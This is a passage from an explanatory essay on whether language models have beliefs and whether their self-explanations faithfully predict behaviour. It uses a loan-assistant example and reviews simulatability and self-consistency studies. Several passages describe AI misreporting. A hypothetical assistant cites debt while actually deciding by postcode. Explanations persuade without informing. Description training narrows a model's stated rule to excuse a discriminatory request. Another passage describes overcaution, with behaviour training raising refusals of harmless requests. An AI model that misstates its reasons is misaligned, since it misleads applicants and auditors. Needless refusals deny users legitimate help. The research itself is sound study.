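*AI Wellbeing* (2025) distinguishes narrow dispositionalism, which leaves conscious experience out of the pattern of dispositions that makes up a belief, from wide dispositionalism, which includes it. Schwitzgebel prefers the wide version, so whether a language model has full beliefs depends partly on whether it is conscious, which may remain disputed for a long time. For practical purposes, he proposes the term "belief*" for the pattern without the experiences. Belief* is probably enough for a bank,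 which needs to know how the assistant will treat the next applicant. The bank still needs evidence beyond the letters, because what a system writes about its reasons is a small part of the pattern.

### Incoherent believers

If coherence is some evidence of belief, incoherence should be some evidence against it, and on the earlier figures it is the stronger evidence. Coherent letters had a probability of 0.9 with belief and 0.6 without it, so finding them raised the probability of belief only from 0.5 to 0.6. Finding incoherent letters would lower it from 0.5 to 0.2.

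However, the figure of 0.9 assumes that believers are nearly always coherent, and people are not. They accept or refuse the same gamble depending on its wording, and their estimates of probability often break the laws of probability. Herrmann and Levinstein conclude that a believer only has to be coherent enough for the idea of belief to be useful. If real believers would pass a hard test only half the time, and systems without beliefs 10 percent of the time, failing it lowers the probability that a system has beliefs only from 0.5 to about 0.36.

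Some incoherence may also come from the way researchers measure belief. In *Latent Coherence*, one model's violations of the laws of probability scattered around zero as the wording of the questions changed, so averaging several answers would reduce most of them. A coherent belief measured with noise might produce this pattern. Another model's violations varied just as much with the wording, but around values other than zero, and asking again did not remove them, which is harder to attribute to noise. This need not mean that the second model has no beliefs, because people also make persistent mistakes about probability.

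Persistent incoherence may mean that a mind is fragmented. In Stalnaker's theory, a fragmented mind has several bodies of belief, each consistent, and uses different ones in different circumstances. For example, a loan officer might correct Dana's repayments to $1,200 in her file after the bureau's letter, but still quote $1,800 from habit whenever she phones. He seems to have two beliefs about her repayments rather than none, and we can predict which one he will act on.

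How easily a mind can fragment depends on how it stores its beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) compares two views. If beliefs are like a map, moving a mountain automatically changes its distance from everything else, and the same map can't easily show the mountain in two places. The map view probably needs several maps, and an account of how they are related, to allow for inconsistent beliefs. If beliefs are like a list of sentences, changing one leaves the others alone until someone works out the consequences, so inconsistency is to be expected. The small model that Hase and colleagues edited behaved more like a list than a map, because it learned where Grace Stone Coates had studied but kept her old occupation.

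Fragmentation, like context, could be used to excuse any contradiction. It explains a contradiction only if an observer can predict which set of beliefs the system will use. An assistant that always uses $1,800 in letters and $1,200 when setting credit limits might have two fragments. If it switches between the two figures at random in the same kind of letter, with the same file, there is no pattern to explain and little reason to credit it with a belief in either. Goldstein and Levinstein's idea of a separate agent in each session is an extreme form of fragmentation, and it has the same limit, because it cannot explain a contradiction within one session.

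Some cases will fall between these two. The assistant might use $1,800 in most letters and $1,200 in most calculations, with many exceptions. Schwitzgebel would accept that such a system neither clearly believes the first figure nor clearly lacks the belief, just as someone who is outgoing with colleagues but shy at parties is not clearly an extravert or an introvert. The auditor could then show the assistant both figures. The loan officer, shown his corrected file, would stop quoting $1,800 on the telephone. If the assistant accepts the correction but uses $1,800 again in the next letter, with the correction still in its prompt, the case for a belief in $1,200 becomes much weaker.

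## How well explanations predict what a model does

The assistant's letters can misstate how it decides even if they never contradict one another. If every refusal letter cites debt but the assistant decides by postcode, an auditor who uses the letters to predict new decisions will eventually guess wrong. Researchers test explanations in this way by measuring simulatability, which is how much an explanation helps an observer predict a system's answers to related questions.

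### Measuring the gain from an explanation

For Dana's refusal, the test would go like this:

1. The assistant decides on her file and writes its letter.
2. The auditor changes the file, for example by lowering her repayments from $1,800 to $1,200, and runs the assistant on the new version.
3. An observer sees the original file, the refusal and the changed file, and predicts the new decision.
4. The observer reads the letter and predicts again.

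At step 3 the observer might guess that the assistant will refuse again, since most of the file is the same. After reading "Your debt is high", the observer would probably switch to an approval. If the assistant does approve the changed file, the letter has improved the prediction. Over many files, the improvement is

gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

This measure favours systems that are hard to predict, because they leave more room for improvement. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, a study from February 2026, therefore divides the gain by the largest gain that was possible:

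normalized gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Suppose the observer predicts 70 of 100 decisions correctly without the letters and 82 with them. The gain is 12 points, and the normalized gain is 12/30, or 40 percent. For a more predictable assistant, the letters might raise the score from 90 to 96. That gain is only 6 points, but the normalized gain is 60 percent because the letters removed 6 of the 10 mistakes. A negative figure means the letters caused more mistakes than they prevented. The normalized figure is unstable when the observer does very well without the letters. If the observer starts at 95 out of 100, one more correct prediction adds 20 percentage points to the normalized gain.

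A system can have a higher normalized gain than another without being easier to predict. In the February study, observers given explanations predicted Gemini 3 Flash correctly 82.4 percent of the time and the much smaller Gemma 3 4B 81.2 percent of the time. Gemma's normalized gain was higher, 36.5 percent against 30.8 percent, because observers had predicted it less accurately without explanations.

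### Explanations of simple classifications

The study covered 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each read short profiles from seven datasets and chose between two options, such as whether a patient had heart disease or whether an employee would soon leave a company. The changed profiles came from the same datasets and differed from the originals in at most two features, so they described realistic cases. Five language models acted as observers and made predictions for 7,000 pairs of profiles.

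Every model's explanations helped the observers on average, with gains of 3.8 to 10.8 points and normalized gains of 11 to 36.5 percent. The normalized gains also varied widely by subject, from 42.8 percent for diabetes to 6 percent for moral dilemmas. Gemma 3 12B's explanations of its moral choices misled the observers, with a normalized gain of −30.4 percent.

In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve and kill the men. Its first answer was consistent with the principle, so only the second decision shows that the model did not follow it. Depending on the model, about 6 to 15 percent of explanations led all five observers to the wrong prediction.

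Some of these mistakes are unavoidable, because no observer can always predict a model that answers partly at random. An observer who always knew Qwen3-32B's most likely answer would reach an estimated normalized gain of 77.8 percent. The actual gain was 35.6 percent, so randomness accounts for only about a third of the shortfall from 100 percent.

The observers' own biases also affect the score, because without explanations they predicted too many changes in a model's answers. When the answer had stayed the same, the observer gpt-oss-20b wrongly predicted a change 35.4 percent of the time without explanations and 18.2 percent of the time with them. Part of the gain may therefore have come from correcting this bias, and a general remark that small differences rarely matter might have corrected it too.

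### Surprising answers and human observers

Six months later, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, reported a much less encouraging result. They built a program that searches conversations, mostly from real users, for surprising responses, then edits the prompts to find what caused them. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of numbers that some code could produce. The code called its two inputs "max" and "min", but "max" did not set the maximum. The model made the mistake in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the program renamed the inputs "a" and "b".

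Karvonen and colleagues then asked two models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B, to explain their own surprising responses. Observers had to judge whether a particular edit would change the behaviour. The explanations did not improve the observers' predictions, whether the observer was as weak as Gemma 3 12B or as strong as Claude Opus 4.8.

The models were trained to explain themselves using tens of thousands of explanations that the program had produced from its experiments. The new explanations helped weak observers but made strong ones less accurate, because the explanations contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

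Another test suggests that the smaller model, Qwen3-8B, learned to admit influence in most cases, with hardly any ability to tell when the admission was true. A user gave an opinion about who was at fault in a personal dispute, and the model agreed. The researchers reran the prompt without the opinion to check whether it had changed the model's verdict. Before training, the model's explanations attributed the verdict to the user's opinion about 1 percent of the time, whether or not the opinion had changed it. After training, they did so 84 percent of the time when the opinion had changed the verdict and 82 percent of the time when it had not.

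People seem to gain less from explanations than many model observers do. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no general-knowledge questions. The study changed questions in seven ways. One was to replace a word with a related one, so that "Could a cheetah outrun a car?" becomes a question about a sports car. The volunteers' accuracy was 61.4 percent without GPT-4's explanations and 63.4 percent with them, a normalized gain of about 5 percent. With only 100 questions for each kind of change, a gain this small could easily be due to chance.

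The volunteers' confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. The combination is worrying for a lender because a letter might make Dana much surer of what would get her a loan without making her much more likely to be right. Hong and Roth describe explanations that persuade without informing. One volunteer read that mail carriers' work is less dangerous than some other jobs and took this as a sign of how GPT-4 would answer a question about police officers.

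In the same study, language models that were weak judges gained about 30 points, and stronger ones gained 15. A model judge's predictions matched people's only about 60 percent of the time on the questions both answered. A bank that used a model to test whether its letters help customers might therefore get far too favourable an answer.

### Why the results differ

| Study | What the model explained | How the question changed | Gain in accuracy |
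|---|---|---|---|
| *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* | A choice between two options about a short profile | One or two listed features | 4 to 11 points |
| Karvonen and colleagues | A surprising response in a conversation | An edit that an investigating model thought might matter | None before training |
| Hong and Roth | A yes-or-no answer about general knowledge | A new word, premise or added fact | 2 points for people, 15 to 30 for models |

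The February and August results conflict less than they seem to. The choice of model is not the main difference, because both studies included Qwen3-8B, and its explanations had a normalized gain of 29 percent in February. The strength of the observers is not the main difference either. Strong observers might have little left to learn, since they gained about 5 points in the February study while weaker ones gained 11 or 12, but even the weak observers in the August study gained nothing from the untrained explanations.

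The tasks are the most likely cause, as Karvonen and colleagues also suggest. A profile lists perhaps ten features, and an explanation that names the important ones covers most of the changes an auditor could make. A long conversation might have hundreds of features, and the explanation may not mention the one an auditor changes. The August study also deliberately looked for mistakes and other oddities, and a model that misread the code probably could not correctly explain why.

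General-knowledge questions are also a problem because observers can often answer them from their own knowledge, or fail because they lack it. An observer who knows why GPT-4 thinks a car is faster than a cheetah still doesn't know how fast GPT-4 thinks a sports car is. The model judges in that study also repeated the model's original answer too often, whereas February's observers did the opposite. Explanations made the judges repeat it less, especially when it was wrong. A gain therefore depends on both the explanation and the observer.

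Routine loan applications resemble the short profiles, so letters about them may well help people predict the assistant's decisions. But an auditor has more reason to examine the surprising decisions, which resemble the cases where explanations did not help.

### Explanations from a different model

An explanation can help predict a model's behavior even if it contains nothing specific to that model. For example, a textbook on heart disease would help someone predict the diagnoses of almost any competent doctor. To measure this effect, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer.

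A model's own explanations still did better than borrowed ones, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points of normalized gain. For the GPT-5 family, the gain was 35.9 percent with the models' own explanations and 31.7 percent with borrowed ones. Borrowed explanations therefore gave most of the benefit. The rest might come from private reasoning the model did before answering, but the Gemma models, which do no such reasoning, still had a 1.7-point advantage.

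Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, found a similar pattern in questions about short passages of text. Llama 3 8B's step-by-step reasoning raised an observer's accuracy by 24 points in predicting Llama's own answers, and by an average of 18.2 points in predicting those of two other models. Explanations that models gave after answering added only 3 to 4 points. Step-by-step reasoning probably helps so much because it works through the same passage that the next question is about.

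Karvonen and colleagues tested for self-knowledge more directly by training Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict how edits would change their own behaviour. They also trained each model to predict the other's behaviour from the same data. Neither model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did. This suggests that any privileged knowledge a model has of itself is small or depends on the task. It does not refute the February result, which concerned explanations from models without such training.

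Agreement between models is even weaker evidence about the model that wrote an explanation. The models that Pal and colleagues tested agreed more often after reading the same written reasoning, and the obvious reason is that they were all working from the same text. The reasoning could lead them to the same answer even if the model that wrote it had reached that answer another way. The models might also share a bias that makes a particular argument persuasive to all of them.

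Pal and colleagues also trained a small DeepSeek model on medical calculations with reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs. Agreement among the readers of its reasoning rose from 11 to 39 percent, but their average accuracy stayed at about 30 percent. In a survey, 15 researchers' ratings of the reasoning followed agreement more closely than accuracy, though the survey compared only four sources of reasoning. If ten models read Dana's letter and all conclude that the bank should refuse her, the bank learns that the letter is clear, but not why its assistant refused her.

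### Training descriptions and behaviour to agree

If a model's descriptions of itself predict its behaviour badly, developers can train the model until the two match. Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Self-CTRL*, did this with Llama 3.1 8B in June. In one prompt the model describes how it handles a type of request, and in a separate prompt it handles one. A function φ scores how well the description fits the behaviour, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The developers choose which side to change with a number λ between 0 and 1:

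loss = λ × (behaviour loss) + (1 − λ) × (description loss)

The training changes only the descriptions when λ is 0, only the behaviour when λ is 1, and both when λ is 0.5.

#### Biased coins

The researchers started with a task in which they could calculate the score exactly. They invented 100 named coins, each with its own probability of heads, and taught the model to produce realistic flips for all of them. They taught it to state the probability for only 50. For 40 of the others, they then rewarded it for stating a probability p that fitted its own flips. With h heads and t tails, the score was

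φ = [h log p + t log(1 − p)] / (h + t)

For 70 heads in 100 flips, the score is −0.61 if the model's stated probability of heads is 0.7, −0.69 if it is 0.5 and −0.76 if it is 0.9. The score is highest when the stated probability equals the share of heads.

The model was never trained to describe the last ten coins, so they tested whether the skill carried over. The researchers measured how well its statements matched its flips using R², which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for statements no better than giving every coin the same average. For these ten coins, R² rose from 0.24 to 0.64. A model that had learned the true probabilities of all the other coins reached 0.62. The trained model could not have memorized the answers, so it must have drawn on what it had learned by producing flips. This is better evidence of self-description than a match on the coins it had practised describing. The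 result doesn't show whether the model read off a stored probability or did something more like simulating a few flips.

#### Rules for refusing requests

There is no exact way to score whether a response follows a rule such as "I will not write hateful content", so Pres and colleagues used eight copies of the model as a jury, each instructed to judge this from a different moral viewpoint. When the training changed behaviour, they added a reward that discouraged needless refusals, because a model that refuses everything is perfectly consistent if its stated rule is to refuse everything.

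The study tested the rules on 400 borderline requests, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the observer. It also measured how often the model complied with harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard safety test.

| What the training changed | Normalized gain from the rules | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −9% | 15% |
| Descriptions | 81% | Somewhat fewer than 15% |
| Both | 66% | 3.5% |
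| Behaviour | −29% | 0.5% |

In another test, Gemini read a rule and wrote requests that the model should refuse if the rule was accurate. The model refused 36 percent of them before training and 92 percent after training on descriptions.

The figure for behaviour training is negative even though the training rewarded following the rules. The original rules were vague, and following them mostly meant behaving as any cautious model would. The training made the model safer and easier to predict, raising Gemini's accuracy without the rules from 73 to 78.5 percent. But the model's own account of its rules still misled Gemini, and the formula implies that reading it lowered accuracy to about 72 percent. The model also refused 10 percent of ordinary, harmless requests, up from 1 percent before the training.

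#### Which side moved

A user asked the model to go through university applications and flag minority candidates who might struggle with the programme's "traditional values". The untrained model had stated a rule against promoting discrimination, but offered to help. After behaviour training, the model stated a similar rule and refused. After training on descriptions, it was still willing to help, and its stated rule was narrowed to things such as recipes for explosives. The jury gave both results a perfect score.

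A high score therefore doesn't show whether the model has improved. Training narrowed the rule automatically, much as a court might reinterpret an inconvenient precedent. To see what changed, an auditor can run the old and new versions on the same files and compare the decisions and letters separately.

When an explanation and the assistant's behaviour disagree, which one should change depends on the kind of statement. Dana's letter reports why the assistant refused her on Monday. If the report is false, the letter has to be corrected, because no later change in behaviour can make it true. But if the bank has announced that it will never refuse anyone because of their postcode, and the assistant does so anyway, the behaviour has to change, because rewriting the announcement would make the bank more honest but no fairer.

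Training also needs cases on both sides of a rule. When Pres and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen3-8B, the model complied with almost every request in the training set. A vague rule about refusals then scored as well as a precise one, because there were hardly any refusals to compare it with. A loan assistant trained only on strong applications would have the same problem.

If such training would have produced a match between words and behaviour whether or not the system had beliefs, then by the earlier comparison of likelihoods, the match is weak evidence about whether it has them. The match can still be good evidence about the system's next decision, as long as the auditor measures it on new cases. Pres and colleagues found improvements on types of request left out of the training, but they did not test requests designed to trick the model.

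Training a model to explain its behaviour can also change that behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues collected their evidence from the original models, so the more the training changed a model's behaviour, the less that evidence applied. In one variant, they penalised Qwen3-8B for changing its ordinary responses, which kept its behaviour almost the same. The model's predictions about itself got no better, but the method would let a bank train an assistant to describe itself without altering the assistant's lending decisions.

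### Prediction without the cause

Simulatability tests, like the reversed questions about films and rivers, compare a model's words with what it does in another case. An auditor can't do this by checking the words against one another. But an explanation can predict decisions well without naming their cause. If the assistant decides by postcode, and most applicants with high debt live in the postcodes it refuses, "Your debt is high" will predict its decisions well. "Because you are 18" had a similar flaw as a sufficient reason, since it guaranteed a refusal although the assistant never considered age.

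The auditor needs files in which the two factors would lead to different decisions, such as high debt in a favoured postcode. Realistic test cases may include few such files because they preserve the usual correlations between factors. An artificial file that changes only the postcode is less realistic, but it tests more directly whether the postcode affects the decision.

In an example from Karvonen and colleagues, such a change exposed the cause of the model's choice. They asked Qwen3-8B to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It chose *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 responses, and its written reasoning mentioned that the show had been a big hit. The show was first on the list, and when the researchers moved it to the end, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 responses. An observer who believed the stated reason would have predicted the choice correctly with the original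 order, but usually wrongly with the show listed last.

Even this experiment identifies a cause in the prompt but not the process inside the model. The model might favour the first item because it gives more weight to the start of a list, or because lists in its training text often began with the best option. Either process would produce the same choices. Karvonen and colleagues therefore define their explanations as claims about behaviour, not about internal computation.

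The same study also gave Claude Opus 4.8 three tools for reading a model's internal activity, but none improved its predictions over reading the conversation alone. One tool describes the activity in ordinary language. When an edit changed the model's behaviour, these descriptions explicitly identified the edited feature as the cause in only 0.6 percent of cases. Altering the internal activity is a more direct way to find an internal cause than reading it, but the researchers did not let Opus do this because it would have come close to running the experiment Opus was supposed to predict.

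Unlike an auditor who can rerun the assistant on a changed file, Dana has to rely on its letter to predict the result when she decides whether to pay off a debt or wait for her credit history to lengthen. The auditor can help her by testing the letters' predictions for the changes that applicants are likely to make after reading them.
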